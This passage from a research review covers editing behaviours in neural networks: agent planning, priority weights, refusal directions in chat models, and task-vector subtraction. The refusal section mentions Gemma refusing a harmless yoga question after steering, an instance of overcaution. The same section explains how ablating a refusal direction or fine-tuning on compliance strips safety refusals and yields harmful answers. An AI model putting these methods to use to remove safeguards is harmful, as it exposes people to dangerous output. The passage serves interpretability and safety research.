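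A possible explanation in the thesis is that strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit and fade as it collects things. A positive offset may therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. In support of this, setting the activations to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze sent the agent into the fourth arm every time. But when the experimenter shuffled the objects, the agent avoided the zeroed arms whatever they contained, so this edit controls where the agent goes, not which object it pursues. The offset also may not work through the mechanism the network normally uses to pick a target, according to the thesis.

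### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that processes the board several times before each move. They trained linear classifiers on the activations at each square. Some predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which side. Others predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. Combined across the board, these predictions look like a plan.

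Bush and colleagues then wrote a different plan into the network. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the classifier's direction for "never" on the squares of the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the direction that led along it. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. This happened in 90.1 to 98.8 percent of cases for the agent's own path, depending on the layer, and in 56.2 to 80.6 percent for the path of a box. Random directions of similar size succeeded in an average of 4 to 34 percent of cases, with a lot of variation.

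In the successful cases, the agent still got every box onto a target. The edit changed how the agent reached its goal, but not the goal itself.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues analyzed another network of the same design and found that 59 of its 96 channels hold the plan directly, for example by being active wherever a box will move right. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 plan channels in the same way cut it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the gap. The plan is therefore stored in identifiable components, but they make up more than half of the network's channels.

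Their most useful result for editing concerns the network's preference for short routes. Training penalised the agent 0.1 per step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no activation in the plan channels that represents route length, so an editor has no such activation to suppress there. The preference arises because the network draws routes outwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time, and the first route to connect, usually a short one, suppresses the others.

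To test this, the researchers started the network with two incomplete routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network took the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it took the shorter one. The preference for shorter routes does exist in ordinary play, but it comes from the way the planner works. To remove it, an editor would have to change the planner, which the network also uses to solve the levels.

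Taufeeque and colleagues did make one change to the weights, though it repaired an ability and left the goal alone. Plans faded out on boards much larger than the 10 by 10 ones used in training. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve one type of level at 40 by 40 that it had failed at 30 by 30. At 1.4, the plan for a level of that size got stuck in a loop. (The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that worked, but its appendix, which describes the experiment, gives 1.2.)

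### A changed priority or a different question

Unlike the game-playing networks, the small models that Ji (2026) trained in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* weigh one consideration against another in a way that resembles ethics, though in a very simple form. The models choose which of two workshops a community group should run. The group may have promised to run one of them, and the other may help more people. Before any edit, the models choose the promised workshop. They choose the one that helps more people only when the group hasn't promised to run the other.

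In the first experiment, a small network reads the two descriptions and also receives a flag indicating which of three questions to answer: which workshop should the group choose, which one keeps the promise, or which one helps more people? It scores the options by

$$f(x,q) = V \tanh(W_x x + W_q e_q + a) + c$$

Here $x$ encodes the descriptions, and the flag $e_q$ selects one of the three columns of $W_q$. Ji overwrote the "choose" column with a copy of the "helps more people" column and changed nothing else. The network then computes identical scores whether it is asked what the group should choose or which workshop helps more people.

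Ji tested 12 separately trained models on conflicts between a promise and a larger group. Each conflict appeared twice, with the order of the options swapped, and Ji counted it as a choice for the larger group only if the model picked that group both times. The edit raised the rate of these choices from 0 to 100 percent in every model. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent on the two factual questions and on choices where the promised workshop was also the larger one. Random edits of the same size to the same column raised the rate to only 0.28 percent and lowered accuracy on the choices without a conflict to 91.1 percent.

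By these measures, the edit is complete and perfectly selective. Ji also rescored the same answers as if the developer had wanted promises to count for less, but still to count. Under this policy, a model should keep a promise if breaking it would help only one or two more people, and break it if the difference is three or more. The edited models got every case with a large difference right, but they also broke the promise in every case with a small one. One model abandoned a promised workshop for four people in favour of an unpromised one for five.

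Ji calls this task substitution. The edit made the model perform a different task, one in which promises play no part, rather than reducing the weight of a promise in its decision. However, Ji chose the second policy afterward, and the copied column wasn't meant to satisfy it. The problem is with the original test, which rewarded favoring the larger group in every conflict and so couldn't distinguish a lower priority for promises from no priority at all.

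### Resetting the weight of a promise

In a second experiment, Ji tried to make a change that a copied answer could not produce. A transformer reads the descriptions and infers how many people each workshop would help and whether the group has made no commitment, an ordinary promise or a formal pledge. A separate final step then scores each workshop as $n + w$, where $n$ is the number of people and $w$ is the weight of the commitment. Training set $w$ to about 12.04 for a promise and 24.07 for a pledge, and Ji reset these to 2.5 and 4.5.

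A workshop for three people that the group has promised to run scores 15.04 before the edit, so an unpromised workshop would need 16 people to beat it. After the edit it scores 5.5, so it still beats an unpromised workshop for five people but loses to one for six. With a formal pledge, the score falls from 27.07 to 7.5, so the pledged workshop beats one for seven people but loses to one for eight. Ji's recorded answers from one model fit these scores. The model kept the promise when the alternative was a workshop for five people and broke it for six, and it kept the pledge against six and broke it for eight.

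The original weights also show that a limited test can mislead. The unedited model was trained on examples in which a commitment always won, but according to the formula, it would break a promise if doing so helped 13 more people. A tester who never tried differences above six would wrongly conclude that the commitment always wins.

Ji ran the edit with six separately trained readers and compared it with simply substituting the answer to "which helps more people?". These are the percentages of cases in which the model made the stated choice in both option orders:

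| Edit | Keeps promise, difference 1–2 | Picks larger group over promise, difference 3–6 | Keeps pledge, difference 1–4 | Picks larger group over pledge, difference 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 8.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Promise weight reset | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Both weights reset | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Factual answer substituted | 0.0 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| Random, same size | 56.7 | 47.5 | 97.9 | 6.7 |

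Resetting the two weights and substituting the answer have identical scores, 100 and 83.3 percent, on the choices that were supposed to change. They differ only on the choices that were supposed to stay the same. A test of an edited priority therefore has to include choices that should stay the same, preferably ones close to the new threshold, where a shortcut is most likely to give the wrong answer.

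A test of the edit also has to check that the model still gets the facts right. In one of Ji's earlier pilots, an edit along a single gradient switched the model's choice to the larger group in 97.9 percent of conflicts, but its accuracy at identifying the larger group fell from 100 to 85.2 percent. Some of those choices may have switched because the model had become worse at comparing numbers.

Resetting the two weights caused no such damage. Accuracy necessarily stayed at 98.6 percent on commitments and 95.4 percent on numbers of people because the edit didn't change the part of the model that reads the text. The 16.7 percent shortfall on large differences with a pledge came from reading errors, mostly cases where the model treated a room number as a number of people.

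The edit's one real side effect was to change how the model chooses between a pledge and a promise. The edit targeted choices between a commitment and no commitment, but the model's two adjustable weights determine both kinds of choice. Before the edit, a pledge outweighed a promise by about 12 people, and afterwards by exactly 2, so a pledge to help three people and a promise to help five now both score 7.5. The model breaks such ties by picking whichever option comes first, which created 36 new cases where the answer depends on the order of the options.

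Ji built this model's trade-off so that the weight of a promise is a single number in a known place. The experiment therefore shows that an editor can reset a priority once someone has isolated it, but not whether anyone could find one in an ordinary language model. The final step was also identical in all six runs, so they tested the reader six times but the priority only once.

Ji describes the work as exploratory. In the first experiment, the same AI assistant proposed the edit and designed the evaluation. Ji has planned a blinded test in which a separate AI system would have to find a suitable edit in a small language model that reads whole prompts. That test has not started because in three attempts Ji couldn't train models that followed both the original policy and the intended one reliably enough to be worth editing.

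## The refusal direction in chat models

Ji could reset the weight of a promise because it was a single number in a known place. The closest equivalent anyone has found in an ordinary chat model controls refusal, the tendency to turn down requests for help with something harmful. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that one direction in the residual stream largely determines whether a model refuses. Later studies have confirmed that the direction strongly affects refusal, but they have revised the explanation of how refusal works.

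### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Before any edit, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers projected one direction out of the residual stream (a different direction for each model), refusals fell sharply and many of the answers became harmful. They checked each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this check would count gibberish as compliance, so they also scored the answers with a model trained to recognize unsafe content.

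Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, and its output gave the reason that yoga might be dangerous.

To test selectivity, Arditi and colleagues compared benchmark scores before and after making the edit in the weights. ARC consists of school science questions, GSM8K of arithmetic word problems, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite popular misconceptions. These are the changes, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family:

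| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Scores on the first three benchmarks barely changed after the edit, but TruthfulQA scores fell in every model. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

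The edit did much worse on coverage. Chat models often run with a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the user's first message. The edited Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9 percent of 159 test requests without its default system prompt, but to only 4.4 percent with it. The two smaller Llama-2 models showed a similar gap, while the system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models. Further tests suggested that this difference between the two model families was not due only to the wording of their prompts, although Llama-2's contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal.

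The edit removes the direction at every layer, so whatever kept Llama-2 from answering when the system prompt was present can't have depended on that direction. Llama-2 must have at least one other way of producing a harmless answer, and a tester who always left out the system prompt would have missed it.

Removing a direction everywhere also doesn't show which components write it. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) studies this by steering at the input of a single layer. With 12 earlier layers, the embedding and two blocks per layer make 25 components that have already written to the residual stream. Steering the outputs of a subset of these components reproduces the effect of steering the whole stream. Refusal may therefore be partly localized as well as low-dimensional, at least at the level of whole blocks.

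Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and say that the meaning of the direction remains unclear. They named the direction after its effect. It might represent refusal, "harm", "danger", or something without a simple name.

### A cone of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

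Because the second requirement penalizes side effects, the optimized directions did less damage. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the averaged direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimized one lowered it to 56.7. Across seven models, the drop was 40 percent smaller on average with the optimized directions. Some of the original drop therefore came from an imprecise choice of direction, but removing the optimized directions still lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.4 points.

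Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions that meet both requirements. They looked for regions in the shape of a cone, which consists of every mixture of a few perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with no negative coefficients:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

If the two basis directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the cone is a quarter of a plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (0.6, −0.8, 0), where the second direction is reversed and would work against the first.

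They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and removed each one separately. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions had much less effect, and in the Qwen 2.5 family their effect fell faster in small models. A plausible reason is that larger models have wider residual streams. The 14-billion-parameter model's has 5,120 numbers, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's has 1,536.

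A small example shows how removing any one of many directions can stop refusal even though the others are still there. Suppose harmful requests produce the activation (1, 1, 0), harmless ones produce (0, 0, 0), and the later layers trigger refusal whenever the first two numbers add up to more than 1.5. Removing (1, 0, 0) from the harmful activation leaves (0, 1, 0), which adds up to 1, so the model complies. Removing (0, 1, 0) has the same effect, and removing (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves a total of only 0.04. Removing any direction whose first two numbers are non-negative and whose third is zero brings the total down to 1 or less.

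But the later layers in this example read only the total, so a model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it has a single mechanism for deciding whether to refuse.

To look for separate mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues needed a stricter test than right angles. They took two perpendicular refusal directions and removed one of them throughout the network. The activation along the other then weakened in the later layers, because the layers in between are nonlinear and can mix the two. They call two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ representationally independent if this doesn't happen at any layer $l$:

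$$\cos\bigl(x^{(l)}, \lambda\bigr) = \cos\bigl(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\bigl(x^{(l)}, \mu\bigr) = \cos\bigl(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu\bigr)$$

Here $x_{-\mu}$ is the activation with $\mu$ removed, and the cosine measures how closely an activation lines up with a direction. Under this condition, removing either direction does not change how closely activations line up with the other.

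Several refusal directions came close to meeting this condition, although each additional one the search found had less effect on its own. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together stopped more refusals than removing one, so each seems to carry something the others don't. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that multiple distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Their evidence for multiple signals is good, but their evidence for multiple mechanisms is weaker, because in a wide residual stream the two coordinates in the example could be representationally independent even if later layers only read their sum. All the directions were also optimized on the same target answers, which the researchers list as a limitation.

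### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six of the categories involve safety, content policy or professional advice. Four cover requests that the model can't carry out, requests that treat it as a person, requests that leave out necessary information, and requests with no determinate answer. The last covers harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

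The categories' directions were clearly different. Two categories' directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and a few pairs were close to 0. The safety and policy categories clustered together, apart from the categories about missing abilities or missing information.

Even so, steering along any of these directions had much the same effect: the model refused more requests, whether or not it should have. At the strength reported for Gemma 2 9B, it refused 92 to 100 percent of the requests it should have refused and 93 to 100 percent of those it should have answered. Rates this close to 100 percent would look alike even if the directions had different effects, but Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths. Refusal rates just rose more gradually with strength for the non-safety directions.

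The choice of direction did change the wording of the refusals. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that the model isn't human, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. The safety directions produced mentions of harm and illegality.

Sparse autoencoders suggested an explanation, which is that each category's direction may be a different mixture of shared and specialized features. A small core of features was active in many kinds of refusal, and a longer list of others belonged to particular styles or subjects. When the researchers rebuilt each category's direction from its refusal features, the result closely matched the original, with an average similarity of 0.85 to 0.97.

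This would also explain why adding directions and removing them give different results. Suppose the first coordinate is the shared core, and two categories have the directions (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71), with a similarity of 0.5. Adding either one adds the same amount of the core. But if the model is refusing along the second direction and an editor removes the first, the activation becomes (0.35, −0.35, 0.71). Half of the core remains, along with everything specific to the second category.

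In experiments by Joad and colleagues, removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50 percent for the four categories about missing abilities and missing information. They also say that safety refusals collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with another of their results. In a combined pool of refused requests, removing the general safety direction reversed only 1.8 percent of refusals in Gemma 2 and 14.1 percent in Llama 3. The mix of categories in the pool could explain some of the discrepancy, but probably not all. A direction computed from all 11 categories reversed 69.5 to 87.1 percent, depending on the model. This higher rate is fairly strong evidence for a shared component, and the gap between the two directions' results shows that a direction found in one kind of refusal can work poorly on others.

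### Recognizing harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give reasons to doubt that removing refusal from a model removes a value, as it might if the model refuses because it objects to harm. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the fixed text between the request and the model's reply.

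Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two positions. At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the last token before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues computed one direction from each position, and in Llama 2 the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1.

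Steering along either direction could cause refusal, so the researchers needed a task in which the two would have different effects. They showed the models a request and asked them to answer "Certainly" if it could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Without steering, a question about how to kill the lights in a room should get a "No". Steering along the harm direction pushed the models towards "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No".

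That last result proves little by itself, because "No" was both the correct answer and the kind of word that steering along a refusal direction might make more likely. The reverse test on harmful requests is more informative. Steering backwards along the harm direction made the models answer "No", so they treated the requests as harmless, but steering backwards along the refusal direction didn't. If the refusal direction represented harm, steering backwards along it should have changed the answer too.

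This suggests that the direction's meaning is closer to "decline this" than to "this is dangerous". Joad and colleagues' results support this reading, since a direction computed from requests with missing information can make a model refuse almost anything. The yoga answer is also consistent with it. Once the edit had made Gemma start refusing, Gemma may have mentioned danger simply because refusals usually continue that way.

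Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal in their activations at the end of a request was almost as strong as before. Results for the refusal signal were similar. The fine-tuned models may therefore have kept both signals and stopped acting on them, rather than losing only the refusal signal. A developer who measured only those signals would conclude that nothing had changed.

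The evidence suggests that refusal is an output habit that comes after a value, rather than a value itself, at least in models of this size. Besides turning down requests, an agent that valued avoiding harm would warn people, prefer the safer of two plans, and take care when nobody had asked for anything dangerous. The refusal direction controls only whether the model turns down requests. Recognizing harm isn't a value either, because someone planning a crime needs to recognize it too.

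A model's habit of refusing depends partly on its recognition of harm. In Llama 3, steering harmless requests along the harm direction produced refusals 94 percent of the time at the most effective layer. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, it produced far fewer refusals than steering along the refusal direction did. The value would be whatever connects the recognition of harm to all of the model's choices, of which refusal is only one. In preliminary tests by Arditi and colleagues, edited models kept their usual personality outside refusal. But testing whether the value survived the edit would require giving the models decisions in which there is nothing to refuse.

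### Training that spreads refusal out

The models Arditi and colleagues studied answered directly, but many newer models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that these models encode refusal in both the residual stream and the chain of thought. When an experimenter steers the activations but keeps the chain of thought fixed, the text partly counteracts the steering. The text also influences the answer without steering.

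*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that none of three candidate directions removed refusal from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, while keeping it coherent. The direction computed at the end of the prompt turned 4 percent of refusals on new requests into coherent answers, and the one computed at the end of the chain of thought turned none. The third, averaged over the chain of thought, stopped 88 percent of refusals, but only by making the model incoherent. All three were computed from averages. Wollschläger and colleagues' results show that a search can find better directions, so a single direction that removes refusal might still exist.

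GPT-OSS-20B also differs from older chat models in many ways besides its reasoning. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison. It trained each of three base models to refuse, using three methods. The first method had the model imitate good answers, the second had it imitate answers that came with reasoning about whether the request was safe, and the third used pairs of better and worse answers. The first two methods used the same 20,000 prompts. The third needed paired answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts, and some of its differences from the other two may come from the data.

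In all three models, the refusal direction differed between methods. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the signal peaked in the middle-to-late layers under the two methods without reasoning. With reasoning, it rose gradually through the whole network. This spread across layers, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as distributing refusal, doesn't show how many directions there are. It also didn't always involve more components. In the Llama model trained with reasoning, a single MLP block near the end had by far the largest measured effect.

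None of the methods achieved all three goals: spreading refusal out, preserving the model's general capability, and keeping refusal correctable with small edits. The first and third conflict almost by definition, because if a developer can adjust a behaviour with a small edit, someone else can probably remove it with one.

The clearest evidence that training can add working refusal directions comes from Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They argue that ordinary models may have several refusal directions, but that losing one is enough to stop refusal. To fix this, they find a refusal direction, remove it, and train the model on harmful requests until it refuses without it. Then they find the next direction, remove both, and train again, for ten rounds.

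In Llama 3 8B, five of the ten directions each noticeably increased refusals of harmless requests when added alone, and three of them made the model refuse more than 90 percent. Removing all ten raised harmful answers only from 0 to 1 percent, which mainly confirms that the training worked, since it had taught the model to refuse without these directions. Removing the directions jointly during training mattered. In a comparison run that removed only the newest direction each round, training still produced five directions that increased refusals when added, but removing all ten together raised harmful answers from 0 to 97 percent. So a model with many directions that cause refusal may still not be able to refuse once they are all removed.

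The method was fairly selective in Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy on general benchmarks fell from 61.2 to 61.0 percent, and the model answered 92 percent of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 98 percent. Gemma 2 9B answered 76 percent of such requests, down from 100 percent.

Coalson and Hong's procedure is also a severe test of whether the edit lasts. Each round starts with a model whose known refusal directions have been removed and trains it on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The models learned to refuse again, even though the researchers kept removing the old directions throughout. Erasing the refusal direction perfectly and permanently would therefore not prevent a later developer from training refusal back in another way.

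In the final Llama model, the first five directions were active on harmful requests, but the last five were hardly active. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds pushed refusal into nonlinear computation that their search for directions couldn't capture. If training put an unwanted disposition into that form, an editor could remove every direction the search found and still leave the disposition working.

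## Subtracting a learned behaviour from the weights

An editor has to find a behaviour's directions before projecting it out, but fine-tuning doesn't require this step. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) proposed recording the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights and subtracting it.

### Arithmetic on weights

They call the recorded change a task vector. If $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the fine-tuned ones, the task vector and the edit are

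$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\tau$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit, and the editor chooses it by testing several values on held-out data. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model. A negative $\lambda$ moves the weights in the opposite direction, which Ilharco and colleagues call negation.

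Suppose a model has only two weights, (1.0, 0.2), and fine-tuning on toxic comments changes them to (1.1, 1.2). The task vector is the difference, (0.1, 1.0). Subtracting it from the original weights gives (0.9, −0.8), and subtracting half of it gives (0.95, −0.3).

Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned weights would restore the original weights, (1.0, 0.2), and remove anything useful the fine-tuning had taught. Negation instead subtracts the vector from the original weights, giving weights that no training run has produced. It relies on the guess that if one step makes a model more toxic, the opposite step will make it less toxic.

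Task vectors can also be added. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, separately on eight tasks such as recognizing car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits. A model with two of the task vectors added kept, on average, 98.9 percent of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on one task each. With all eight added, the best model kept 91.2 percent, so the updates interfere with one another as more are added.

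A third operation works by analogy. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp data, the researchers took the task vector for classifying Amazon reviews, added the vector from training on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted the vector from training on unlabelled Amazon text. A small language model edited this way reached 89.9 percent accuracy, compared with 88.6 percent when fine-tuned only on labelled Amazon reviews and 91.1 percent when fine-tuned on labelled Yelp reviews.

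The models in all these experiments shared an architecture and a set of starting weights. This matters because, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, so neuron 17 in one network needn't correspond to neuron 17 in another. Models fine-tuned from the same weights mostly keep their neurons matched. They also tend to have a path of good models between them in weight space, which helps to explain why averaging their weights works. This gives less support to negation, which produces a model that doesn't lie between the original and the fine-tuned one.

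### Making GPT-2 less toxic

In the best-known use of negation on a language model, Ilharco and colleagues reduced the toxicity of GPT-2 Large. They first fine-tuned it on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 out of 1. The fine-tuned model wrote toxic text 57 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent for the original. Subtracting the task vector from the original weights lowered the original model's rate from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, or about 8 of the 1,000 texts they scored. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

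A random vector of the same size changed neither number, so the direction of the edit matters. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse than the edit on both measures, with 1.8 percent toxic texts and a perplexity of 17.2. Gradient ascent trains the model to be bad at predicting toxic comments. After it, no texts counted as toxic, but perplexity exceeded 10 billion, so the model had stopped producing usable language.

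Subtraction therefore passes the test of effect here, and the model still writes fluently. But fluency on Wikipedia text is a weak test of selectivity, because it would hardly reveal whether the model had lost the ability to recognize an insult or summarize a complaint about abuse. An average over 1,000 texts also doesn't show whether someone who tried to provoke the model could still get toxic replies.

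### When subtraction leaves the rest alone

Ilharco and colleagues noticed that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, and suggested that this is why they interfere so little. The exceptions were related tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. Adding the vector for the first can improve accuracy on the second, so subtracting it would probably reduce that accuracy somewhat.

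Even when weight changes are at right angles, however, their effects may not be independent. Suppose a network's output is $w_1 w_2$, its weights are (1, 1), and two task vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding either vector alone raises the output from 1 to 2, but adding both raises it to 4, rather than the 3 that independent effects would give.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, therefore defined the property an editor needs in terms of the network's outputs, and named it weight disentanglement. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output on input $x$, let $D_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$, and let $\alpha_t$ be the strength with which an editor applies its task vector. The network is disentangled for these tasks if

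$$f\Bigl(x;\ \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Bigr) = \begin{cases} f(x;\ \theta_0 + \alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t\\ f(x;\ \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to none of the tasks}\end{cases}$$

Each task vector then changes the output only on its own task's inputs. The definition assumes that no input belongs to two tasks.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that CLIP comes close to this for small changes to its weights and departs from it for larger ones. They could improve matters by linearizing the network, which means replacing it with its best straight-line approximation around the original weights:

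$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + (\theta-\theta_0)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

In the example above, the linearized network gives 3 when both vectors are added. Linearizing also means that subtracting a task vector changes each output by the same amount as adding it, in the opposite direction. If adding the vector leaves the output for a picture of a dog unchanged, subtracting it does too. In an ordinary network, subtracting it could still change that output.

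Subtraction removed much more of the target skills when the network was linearized. The researchers subtracted as much as they could while keeping at least 95 percent of the original accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs that served as the control. In the smallest CLIP model, ordinary fine-tuning and subtraction lowered average accuracy on the eight target tasks from 48.4 to 24.0 percent. Applying the same vectors to the linearized network lowered it to 14.8 percent, and fine-tuning the linearized network from the start lowered it to 10.9 percent. An untrained network scored 5.3 percent, so little of the original skill remained. ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4 percent to between 60 and 61 percent in all three cases.

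Disentanglement seems to be a by-product of pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the same small architecture from random starting weights. The networks averaged 48.5 percent accuracy on the tasks one at a time, but adding the task vectors together gave 5.5 percent, which is chance. Pretraining happened to separate these tasks in the weights, but an editor can't assume it did the same for another behaviour.

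Linearizing doesn't ensure disentanglement either. In a linearized network, a task vector changes the output on an input $x$ by $\tau^{\mathsf T}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, which can be far from zero on another task's inputs. In *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) addressed this by training only the weights to which the output is least sensitive, leaving 90 to 99 percent of the weights untouched. The least sensitive weights were much the same for every task. In CLIP, subtraction then worked about as well as it did with linearized fine-tuning, and each training step took less than a quarter as long.

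Results for language models were much weaker. In the largest CLIP model, ordinary subtraction lowered target accuracy from 65.5 to 20.6 percent. In T5-Large, a language model, it lowered accuracy only from 51.7 to 41.5 percent. Linearized fine-tuning did no better, and Iurada and colleagues' method lowered accuracy to 37.2 percent. They conclude that removing a language task without damaging others is inherently harder. That may be true, but T5-Large also started with lower accuracy on its tasks than CLIP, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

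Their comparison also included TIES, a method for reducing interference when merging several models. It keeps only the largest entries of each task vector and resolves cases where two vectors push the same weight in opposite directions. TIES helped when the researchers added vectors in CLIP, but it removed almost all the effect of subtraction in T5-Small. Subtraction with TIES lowered accuracy only from 55.7 to 55.0 percent, while plain subtraction lowered it to 43.1 percent. The many small changes that TIES discards apparently produced most of the effect in that model, although discarding them made almost no difference in T5-Base.

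### Related behaviours are harder to separate

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, proved conditions under which a merged model does well on one task and badly on another. Their proofs cover a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and tasks with two possible answers. In each task a single pattern in the input determines the answer, and $\alpha$ measures how similar the two tasks' patterns are, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). The merged model has weights

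$$\theta_0 + \tau_1 + \lambda\tau_2$$

If the tasks are unrelated, the model keeps the first task and fails at the second for any $\lambda$ of zero or below, as long as the subtraction isn't too strong. If they are opposed, a range of negative values works. If they are similar, the proof covers only modest similarity and allows only zero or slightly positive values of $\lambda$, so it doesn't support subtraction.

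For unrelated tasks, the theorem allows $\lambda = 0$, which means leaving out the second task vector. The merged model then fails at the second task because it never learned it. Removing a disposition that a model already has is harder, so the theorem is weaker evidence about removal than it may seem.

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an image model had to tell whether a coloured digit was odd or even. In the task to be kept, colour gave the right answer for 95 percent of digits. In the task to be removed, it did so for 50, 90 or 5 percent, depending on how the two tasks were related. The researchers picked the $\lambda$ that produced the largest gap in accuracy:

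| Relation between tasks | Best $\lambda$ | Accuracy on kept task (%) | Accuracy on removed task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Similar | 0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Opposed | −1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

No amount of subtraction helped when the tasks were similar. A model that ignored the digit and used only its colour would get almost exactly the scores in the other two rows, so subtraction may have destroyed the model's ability to tell odd from even, despite the apparent success. The score on the kept task wouldn't show this damage, because a control task can only detect damage to abilities it requires, and colour was enough to do well on this one.

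### How the cost grows with strength

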